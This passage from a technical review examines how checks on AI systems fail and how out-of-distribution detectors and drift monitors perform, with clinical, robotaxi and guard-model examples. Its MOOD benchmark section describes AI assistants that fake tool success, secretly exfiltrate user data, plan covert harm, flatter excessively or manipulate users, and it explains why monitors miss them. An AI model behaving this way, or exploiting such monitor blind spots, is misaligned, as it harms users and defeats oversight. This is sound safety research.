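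Besides the backlog, dark traffic signals contributed to the jams by slowing all the traffic in the city, and police had to direct vehicles by hand. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff who treat each car separately may then struggle to clear a street, because one car has to move before another can. Waymo has not said how many requests it received, how many staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so its account establishes that the backlog contributed to the congestion but not by how much.

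Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests to staff, but it also means that people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. The change is worthwhile only if staff rarely needed to correct those decisions, and Waymo also doesn't say how often they did.

### Accuracy, coverage and capacity

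These failures fall into three kinds. A check fails in accuracy when it gives wrong verdicts, in coverage when some cases or faults never get a proper verdict, and in capacity when it refers more cases to people than they can handle.

| Case | Main failure | First clear sign |
|---|---|---|
| Epic alert at Michigan, 2018–19 | Accuracy | Study of past records |
| Epic alert during COVID-19 | Capacity; accuracy unknown | Nurses' complaints |
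| Epic alert, second version | Coverage in the first hour | Study of live scores |
| Breast AI in Scotland and London | Accuracy (threshold) | Jump in call-backs |
| Breast AI in Switzerland | Accuracy (threshold and ranking) | Study of past images |
| GPT-4o update | Coverage of sycophancy | Two days of general use |
| Waymo in the power cut | Capacity | Cars stopped in the street |

The evidence that something unfamiliar caused the failure is strongest for the Scottish mammograms, because the timing of the upgrades rules out most other explanations. It is weakest for the Epic alert at Michigan, which may never have been good at warning doctors before they acted. The reconstructed sepsis models lost accuracy as the hospital changed, but they were never in use.

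An accuracy problem is easier to fix when the system still ranks cases well, as in Scotland and London, because a new threshold may be enough. No threshold can restore a ranking that has deteriorated, as it did in the neural network that lost its diagnosis codes, so someone has to retrain or replace the model.

An upgrade to a hospital's X-ray machines could also leave it short of arbitrators, the people who settle disagreements between readers. If the London system had been acting as a second reader with its original threshold, its extra call-backs would have gone to arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing a human second reader with the AI would increase arbitration work by 60% even at the intended threshold, although total reading time would fall by about a third.

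People quickly noticed failures that created extra work or visible trouble. Nurses complained within weeks, the London researchers saw the call-backs within about two weeks, and stranded cars drew attention the same day. Missed cases were much harder to notice. Only studies with known outcomes showed that the Epic alert had missed two-thirds of septic patients at Michigan, or that the Swiss system would have missed a third of the cancers found on one make of machine. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent false alarms and backlogs relative to checks that have stopped catching what they should.

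## Can a system tell that a single case is unfamiliar?

An OOD detector has to measure something that tends to change when a case is unfamiliar. Common choices are the checker's confidence, the predictability of the text, the distance from known examples, disagreement among several models, and a model's stated confidence. Each of these can look normal on a new kind of case or strange on a familiar one.

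### The checker's own confidence

The simplest detector reuses the probabilities that a classifier already computes. If a classifier gives a photograph a 97% chance of showing a dog and a 3% chance of showing a cat, its confidence is the highest probability, 97%. The detector flags any photograph for which this confidence falls below a threshold.

Low confidence is a sign of difficulty, which is not the same as unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, confidence and similar scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. Familiar photographs that contained several kinds of object were also hard to separate from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

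They found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on familiar data, but its confidence scores failed to flag over 90% of the examples from two other datasets as unfamiliar. One of those datasets uses the same task with sentences from a different source, so the model may have been right to be confident about many of its examples. Failing to flag examples that the model judges correctly does little harm to an organisation that mainly wants correct verdicts.

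### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A detector can use a model trained on safe conversations and flag any conversation with unusually high perplexity.

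Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a few odd ones barely affect it. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 195 have a probability of 0.5 and five have a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is about 2.3. A harmless chat about an uncommon hobby, in which every token has a probability of 0.4, has a perplexity of 2.5 and is therefore rated as more unusual. The averaging probes for Gemini failed on long prompts for much the same reason.

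A model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar cases. When Li and colleagues made a statistical model fit familiar images steadily worse, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. The model estimates how probable a case is among familiar ones. To judge whether the case came from another source, we would also need to know how probable it is in that source.

### Mahalanobis distance

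A neural network turns each case into a list of activations, which we can treat as a point in space. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new point x is from the centre of the familiar points, allowing for the way those points spread out:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the familiar points. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise and fall together.

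Take just two coordinates, a patient's blood pressure in the left arm and in the right. Suppose both average 120 with a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.9. If a and b are the two readings in standard deviations from the average, the formula becomes

d² = (a² + b² − 2 × 0.9 × a × b) / (1 − 0.9²)

A patient with a blood pressure of 150 in both arms is at (2, 2), and one with 150 in the left arm and 90 in the right is at (2, −2). Both points are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the patient with matching readings and 8.9 for the other, because high blood pressure is common but a gap of 60 between the arms is very rare.

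The method works only if the coordinates capture what is new about a case. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger image models, using only the most relevant directions among the activations raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one kind of image made detection of other kinds worse.

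A tightly clustered new group can also seem more normal than familiar cases. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus the spread of its members around that centre. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised each text with nine numbers taken from a language model's activations. With nine numbers, familiar texts have an average squared distance of about 9, nearly all of it from spread. If a new group's centre adds 1 and its spread adds 5, its average is only 6.

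Saghir found this pattern in hate speech. With harmless tweets as the reference and texts of similar length, scoring tweets by their distance from the centre gave an AUROC of 0.44, so hateful tweets ranked as slightly more normal than harmless ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.64 with the same nine numbers, which shows that they contained useful information. On spam, distance still worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74.

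Saghir also found that another detector had been using text length as a shortcut. Its AUROC on spam fell from 0.92 to 0.53 when the texts compared were of similar length.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Trust The Typical*. They fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts. It judges each new text by its position among its nearest neighbours instead of its distance from a single centre. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the offensive texts in one dataset, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

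However, the safe prompts were instructions for chatbots and the offensive texts came from social media, so a detector that only told tweets from instructions would also have done well. Saghir took harmful and harmless texts from the same source, which is a fairer test of whether a detector responds to harm. Saghir's detector also used different features, so the two results are compatible. An organisation should want the same-source test before relying on such a detector.

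### Disagreement among models

If several models trained on the same data give different answers to a case, the data probably didn't determine the answer, so their disagreement can be a sign that the case is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues found that their image classifiers differed more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, which suggests that this can work. But this method misses unfamiliar cases on which the models all make the same mistake.

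Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement among models reveals unfamiliar cases, using a simulated robot that pushes a block. Three models predicted what the robot's camera would show next. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement among the models fell by 23%. A disagreement threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

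All three models had learned to use the block's position but to ignore how it responded to a push, which is what reveals a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied set of models of this type to help. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image did detect the problem, but only after the robot had moved.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates the error that disagreement between models can reveal from the error that all the models share. Disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. With a typical exponent from the paper's measurements, models ten times as large disagree about 24% less. The shared error shrinks faster, so disagreement captures a growing part of the error in large models. But models that share most of their training disagree much less than models trained separately, which is a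 drawback of fine-tuning several copies of one model to save compute. The measurements concern predicting the next token, so they are only indirect evidence about safety checks.

Disagreement between genuinely different models is more promising. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the answers where a model's own uncertainty was lowest, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Comparing models can therefore catch some confident errors, but not those that models from different companies share.

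### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model can also state its confidence in words. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested this on patients' records. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model stated about 86% confidence but was right 49% of the time, and its confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance. With worked examples, its stated confidence rose to about 94% and was no lower for difficult cases than for easy ones.

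A model's activations may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was near chance. But such probes need training on labelled answers. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that its improvements in calibration did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar subjects. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the calibration of stated confidence also gets worse under distribution shift, which is when an organisation would most need it.

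### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues compared several of these detectors on their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The benchmark tests how well guard models catch kinds of failure absent from their training, and whether OOD detectors help. Existing guard models are poorly suited to this test because their developers trained them on vast amounts of safety data. Even if researchers found a new kind of failure, developers would soon add it to the next model's training data.

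Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven known kinds of failure. Four of these involve unusual prompts:

- *Jailbreaks*, such as harmful requests written in code.
- *Tool-call deception with missing tools*. The assistant claims to have used software that doesn't exist, or reports success after an error.
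- *Hidden tool calls*. The assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing a user's data to a third party.
- *Insecure code*, written in answer to an ordinary programming request.

The other three combine familiar prompts with unusual answers. In *scheming* answers, the assistant's visible reasoning includes a plan to harm the user without being detected. In *extreme sycophancy*, the assistant flatters the user lavishly and puts flattery ahead of the truth. In *controlling* answers, the assistant subtly steers users towards actions that will harm them.

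An LLM judge searched the training data for these failures. It flagged fewer than 3% of the labelled conversations for every kind except controlling answers, for which it flagged 7.8%. The researchers attribute the matches mostly to the judge's mistakes. Still, controlling answers may be the most familiar of the seven kinds, since they resemble ordinary bad advice.

To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, Feng and colleagues added their scores:

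combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They chose the largest weight, λ, that did not lower recall on familiar failures, so the held-out failures did not affect the choice. They then set each threshold so that the method flagged 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations. Each threshold therefore depends on the roughly 22 highest-scoring conversations. The table gives recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

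| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
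| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, which includes the familiar failures. On the seven held-out kinds of failure alone, the two detectors together raised recall from 31% to 39%.

Every method in the study caught less than 20% of each kind of tool-call deception and of the insecure code. Perplexity made the results for tool calls worse. Many tokens in a sycophantic answer are improbable because the flattery runs throughout, but a deceptive tool call may contain only a few odd tokens, and averaging hides them. The lie can consist of ordinary words, such as "Your playlist has been created successfully", that only the preceding error message shows to be false.

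Knowing which kind of failure to look for makes a large difference. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector built specifically to catch AI agents falsely reporting success. When it flagged 10% of the agents' runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, while the best LLM judge caught 13%. Half of its flags were false alarms. These figures aren't directly comparable with MOOD's, because a 10% flag rate is much looser than MOOD's threshold. But someone had to identify this kind of failure before anyone could build the detector.

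Mahalanobis distance had an eight-row average of 44.8% when it used the guard model's activations at the last token, and 39.3% when it used the mean of the activations over all tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains how taking the mean can cause such a drop. Two texts with very different tokens can have the same mean, and they then get the same distance.

An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single one. This was a weak test of disagreement as a signal, because all five were fine-tuned copies of one model with highly correlated scores, and Feng and colleagues used the highest of the five scores instead of measuring disagreement directly. A model asked to state its uncertainty averaged only 10.3% alone, but adding its score to the guard model's raised the average from 38.8% to 41.2%.

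The benefit of detectors also varied between models. A guard model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% with both detectors, slightly more than the 36.0% that a guard model about 20 times as large averaged without them. On the largest Gemma model, though, the detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

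### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's did, and enough variety might teach a model to recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues checked this by adding some of the held-out failures to the training data and testing on the rest.

Some of the seven kinds of failure resemble each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For example, training on one kind of tool-call deception helps with the other. The researchers therefore compared two setups for each kind of failure. In the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a catch if any of the six flagged the conversation. In "all-but-one", they trained a single model with all six kinds added. Both setups benefit from similarities between kinds, but only the single model could learn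 something more general from seeing the six together.

For Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 82% of scheming, while the union caught 58%. It also caught more hidden tool calls, 41% compared with 24%. On the other five kinds, the two were close or the union did better. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures, but not reliably.

The comparison may understate the value of variety. Each model in the union had its own 1% false positive rate, so the six could wrongly flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single model was limited to 1%. The all-but-one models also averaged 52% on the held-out kinds, above the 39% that the two OOD detectors achieved with the original training data. Most of that gain came from scheming and the two kinds of tool-call deception. Variety did not solve the problem, since insecure code stayed at 2%.

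Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Such a category works when its examples resemble the unfamiliar cases that come later.

### What the false alarms cost

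To measure how often the detectors flag unfamiliar but harmless conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds.

| Method | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
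| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The guard model's perfect score of 0% offers limited reassurance because the test included no harmful Swahili conversations. A model that let every Swahili conversation through would have scored the same.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. A small amount of data can therefore reduce false alarms from a known kind of harmless input, although 7.6% is still several times the intended 1%. Someone also has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. The next unfamiliar language or file format could cause many more false alarms.

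Even without such a wave, rare failures take a lot of work to find. Suppose 100 of a company's million conversations contain a new kind of failure and the rest are familiar and safe. A 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. At MOOD's average recall for held-out kinds, the guard model alone catches about 31 of the 100 failures, and adding both detectors raises this to about 39. (The published averages, which include familiar failures, would give 39 and 46.) With the detectors, reviewers find one new failure for every 257 flagged conversations they read. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations takes more than 330 hours.

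If 10,000 of the safe conversations are in a language missing from the reference data, the combined detectors also flag about 9,800 of those, which nearly doubles the false alarms to about 19,700. The guard model alone would flag hardly any of the 10,000.

Raising the threshold reduces the review work but also the number of catches. For half the flags to be correct at 39 catches, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.004%. The company couldn't verify a rate that low with MOOD's 2,160 safe conversations, because even if none were flagged, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 0.14%. The benefit of using both detectors in MOOD was also smaller at a false positive rate of 0.5%, where the eight-row average rose from 33.7% to 35.5%.

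Lowering the guard model's threshold is an alternative to adding detectors. When Feng and colleagues allowed the guard model to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, it averaged 44.1% on its own, close to the 45.7% it reached with both detectors at 1%. In the example, the lower threshold would add about 10,000 false alarms, roughly as many as the unfamiliar language does. So the better choice depends on how many harmless but unfamiliar conversations the company receives, which MOOD doesn't measure.

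### When detection is possible at all

Some of these failures are specific to particular detectors, while others would affect any detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can approach the performance of the best possible detector as it gets more examples. They required the algorithm to succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases within a given range.

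They proved that this is impossible if the range includes every combination, because familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. Suppose every patient with a new disease has readings that 10% of familiar patients also have. Flagging those readings catches all the new patients but raises false alarms on 10% of the familiar ones. If α is the share of patients with the new disease, flagging has an error rate of 0.10 × (1 − α) and passing has an error rate of α, so flagging is better only if α is above about 9%. Familiar examples contain no information about α, so adding more of them cannot show whether flagging is better.

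Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be impossible even when no unfamiliar case looks exactly like a familiar one, because there are infinitely many places where unfamiliar cases could be. In a 2024 extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, they proved similar limits for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

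Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) considered the case where every unfamiliar case is more than a known distance τ from any case the familiar distribution can produce. A detector can then flag everything farther than τ from every familiar example. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as more familiar examples fill the gaps. If the familiar cases also occupy a region of limited size, the researchers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

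This helps explain why detectors do well on benchmarks where the unfamiliar images look nothing like the familiar ones. But an organisation can't know the distance τ for failures it has never seen, and the detectors in MOOD missed nearly all of the insecure code.

A detector that reduces each case to a single number can also miss unfamiliar cases because very different cases can receive the same number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on an earlier proof that, for almost any such score, some different population of cases would produce exactly the same scores as the familiar one. In the blood pressure example, many combinations of readings lie at the same distance from the centre. A new disease that moved patients among those combinations would leave the distances unchanged. Another score might reveal the disease but would miss other changes.

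Updating the threshold automatically doesn't remove these limits. When scores rise, familiar cases may have become a little stranger, or new outliers may have arrived that resemble the strangest familiar cases. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled cases can't always distinguish the two. Let α now be the intended false positive rate and π the share of outliers. A method without labels that keeps false alarms under control when familiar cases drift can't guarantee more than

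α / (π + α × (1 − π))

of the detections that a perfectly chosen threshold would make. If both are 1%, the ceiling is about 50%. If outliers rise to 5% of cases, it falls to 17%, so the guarantee is weakest when unfamiliar cases are most common.

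## Can monitoring detect that the stream of cases has changed?

A change can show up across a thousand cases even if no single case looks strange. One patient with a moderately high sepsis score is unremarkable, but twice as many such patients as last year would suggest that something has changed. Monitoring compares recent cases with those used in validation, often before anyone knows the right answers for the recent ones.

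### Comparing two batches of scores

A *two-sample test* estimates how often two batches from the same distribution would differ as much as the two being compared. It raises an alarm if the estimate is below 5%. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on images. The best one overall used only the scores that a classifier already gives each image, so an organisation could run it with little extra work.

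For a sepsis alert, take n scores from validation patients and n from recent patients. For every possible score z, work out the share of each batch that scored z or lower, F(z) for the old batch and F′(z) for the new one. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F(z) − F′(z)|

At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if D is above about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.061 for two batches of 1,000.

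In the hard winter from the first section, sepsis rose from 5% to 10% of patients, and the share who triggered the alert rose from 13.5% to 17%, a gap of 0.035 at the alert's threshold. Additional septic patients replaced only 5% of the mix, so apart from sampling noise the gap can't exceed 0.05 at any score. A test on 1,000 patients from each period would probably miss this doubling of sepsis.

Many classifiers give each case one score per category, so checking them all can take several tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests uses the 0.5% level. For batches of 1,000, this increases the gap needed to raise an alarm from 0.061 to 0.077.

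They altered some or all of the new images, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and counted how often the test noticed.

| Share of images altered | Detected with 50 new images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 84% | 86% |

These averages combine results for very different changes. The test detected large changes more than half the time with only 20 images, but it detected slight noise only 10% of the time even with 10,000.

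### When new cases are too rare to notice

Suppose a new kind of case makes up a share p of the stream and everything else stays the same. If G(z) is the share of new cases that score z or lower, the gap at z is p × |G(z) − F(z)|, which can't be larger than p. For a gap of p to reach the threshold, each batch needs at least

n = 2 × (1.36 / p)² ≈ 3.7 / p²

cases.

| New cases as a share of the stream | Cases needed per batch | New cases among them |
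|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93 | 19 |
| 10% | 370 | 37 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 3,700 |

A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a day would need 37 days to collect 37,000, and 370 patients with the new disease would have passed through by then. The rarer the new cases are, the more of them get through before the test can detect the change. These figures assume that the alert's scores separate new patients perfectly from familiar ones. A very large validation batch would roughly halve the number of recent patients needed, to 18,500. With batches of equal size, correcting for tests on ten scores would raise the number from 37,000 to 60,000.

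The limit applies to this test, which looks for a difference anywhere in the distribution. If the new cases have scores that no familiar case has, counting those scores will find them much sooner, but that amounts to detecting unfamiliar cases individually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection when only 10% of cases have changed.

If the alert gives new patients the same scores as familiar ones, monitoring those scores can't detect the change, however many patients are included. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change while scores stay the same, but speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it. That seems optimistic for rare cases that a checker confidently misjudges.

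Testing smaller groups can help. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable totals can conceal drift within vulnerable populations. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one participant described a model that performed well on one group but failed on others. Suppose all the patients with the new disease are on one of 20 equally large wards. They are 1% of the hospital's patients but 20% of that ward's. Even with a correction for 20 tests, the ward's test reaches the threshold after about 170 patients, by which time the hospital has admitted about 3,300. But somebody has to choose the groups before knowing where the new cases will appear.

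### Which changes do harm?

With enough cases, a two-sample test also detects changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues' test flagged a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set slanted slightly more to the right. The difference didn't noticeably harm the classifier.

To judge whether a change is harmful, they trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. They then looked up the right answers for the images it was most sure were new, and compared the original classifier's answers with them. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. It's a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but the second classifier did badly with 100 or fewer new images.

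How bad a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's accuracy. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested a digit classifier on several kinds of altered image. Moving the digit within the frame looked to people like the least harmful change, but it was the only one that consistently and seriously reduced accuracy.

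Garg and colleagues proved that estimating the harm without labels requires an assumption about the shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that only the share of bad cases and a few inputs can change, possibly together, while the other inputs keep the same relation to them. On real datasets, its method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. Its estimates can still be badly wrong if the assumption doesn't hold.

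### Training models to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test for harmful change that checks whether the training data determine the answers to the new cases. The method, called the Detectron, trains extra classifiers to agree with the original classifier on familiar cases but disagree with it on the new ones. This is difficult when the new cases are of a familiar kind, because an answer that contradicts the original classifier usually also contradicts the training data. The training data constrain the classifiers less on unfamiliar cases, so disagreeing is easier.

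The method gives each of q new cases a weight of 1/(q + 1), so disagreeing with the original classifier on all of them counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. This keeps the extra classifiers accurate on familiar cases. Each further classifier is trained to disagree only on the new cases where the earlier ones agree with the original. The method repeats this procedure 100 times with held-out familiar cases in place of the new ones. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new cases is higher than in 95% of those runs.

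With ten tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the Detectron identified the change in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. With ten heart-disease records from other health systems, a version that measures how evenly the classifiers' predictions are split detected the change in 45% of trials, compared with 15% for the best competing method. With 50 records, that version detected it in every trial, but one competing method reached 98%.

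In these experiments every new case came from the changed source. If only 1% of a stream is new, a random batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no new cases, and so nothing unusual to cause disagreement. The results therefore show that the method is good at recognising a new hospital from a few patients, but not that it can spot a few new patients among familiar ones.

The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input hasn't changed, so it can't detect a new definition of sepsis. Disagreement shows that the training data leave an answer open, but the original classifier may still be right. All three main tests involved substantial drops in accuracy, so they don't show how often the Detectron would raise an alarm about a harmless change.

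### Checking every day without more false alarms

If a hospital tests each day's patients separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days in which nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem when they kept rechecking one growing batch with an ordinary test, and the chance of a false alarm soon passed the intended 10%. Dividing the allowed chance of a false alarm among all future tests solves this, but makes each test much less likely to detect a real change.

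They use bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. An alarm goes off when

lower bound on the error rate since deployment > upper bound on the error rate at validation + tolerance

The sepsis alert was wrong about 10.5% of patients in validation. With 1,000 validation cases, the upper bound on its true error rate might be 2.5 percentage points higher, as in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations. If the hospital tolerates a further 5 points, the alarm goes off once the data show that the error rate since deployment is above 18%. Staff can check as often as they like, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the level they chose. This guarantee doesn't assume any particular kind of shift, but it does require independent cases, a limit on how much any one mistake can count, and the right answers, which may arrive late.

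Averaging the error rate over all patients since deployment can hide a late change. Suppose the alert handles 10,000 patients with its usual 10.5% error rate, and then the rate jumps to 30%. The average doesn't reach 18% until another 6,250 patients have passed through. Starting a new test at every time point, and stopping when any of them raises an alarm, avoids this problem. However, this method will probably raise a false alarm eventually, so the hospital can control only the average time until one happens.

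The tolerance can also hide rare failures. If a new disease makes up 1% of patients and the alert is wrong about all of them, the overall error rate rises from 10.5% to 11.4%. A monitor with a 5-point tolerance is set to ignore that rise, however many patients it checks. Even with no tolerance, small increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay varies inversely with the rise in average loss.

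#### Betting against "nothing has changed"

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use *conformal test martingales*, which work like a series of bets. For each new case, the method calculates p, the share of cases so far that are stranger, for example because the model's prediction was further off. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

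A bettor could start with $1 and bet that p will be small. One of the bets that Vovk and colleagues use multiplies her money by 1.5 − p, so she gains 40% if p is 0.1 and loses 40% if it is 0.9. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and her chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at $100. If p were 0.1 for every case after a change, she would go from $1 to $100 in 14 cases.

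Rare new cases wouldn't make her rich. A 40% gain followed by a 40% loss turns $1 into $0.84, and in the long run she loses about 4.4% per familiar case. A new case can add at most 50% to her money, so she profits only if new cases make up more than about 10% of the stream. Vovk and colleagues' monitor also bets on large values, but it limits its losses by keeping some money out of play. A bet aimed only at the strangest cases could do better if the new cases look strange.

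In the main experiment, models trained to predict the quality of white wine were then given only red wines. With a threshold of $100, a monitor that tracked whether predictions were too high or too low raised its median alarm after 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the model. For a monitor that ignored quality ratings and measured only distance from the training wines, the median alarm came after 29. This monitor was the fastest, but it would also raise an alarm about red wines whose quality the model predicted well.

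The method assumes that, if nothing has changed, the order of the cases carries no information. This assumption fails in a hospital that sees different patients at weekends. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the validation cases to match mild changes in the inputs, so that only changes the reweighting can't account for count towards an alarm. An influx of young adults then need not cause an alarm if the sepsis model already predicts well for them.

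In a test on medical spending data, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm about a change that had made the model's prediction ranges more reliable, but WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test on the same reweighted predictions. Both methods need labels. WATCH also needs good estimates of how the mix of inputs has changed, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of cases that were missing from the validation data.

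#### With few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts how wrong the first one is. They use labelled data to choose a threshold of predicted error that separates large errors from small ones, then track how many new cases exceed it. In a test with US census data, they trained models to predict income using each state's 2014 data and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1%.

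The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the second model doesn't start to flag more cases that the first model gets right. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But the guarantee doesn't cover missed changes. The second model learns from the first one's past mistakes, so it may miss new kinds of mistake.

A few human labels can correct such estimates. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have an AI system label most cases and people label a small sample. Suppose a checker is wrong on 12% of the cases that people haven't labelled, according to the AI's labels. On the sample, its error rate is 14% according to the AI's labels but 20% according to the human labels. The method adds the 6-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error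 rate of 18% for the stream. If the sample is representative, the estimate is right on average however bad the AI's labels are, but better labels make it more precise.

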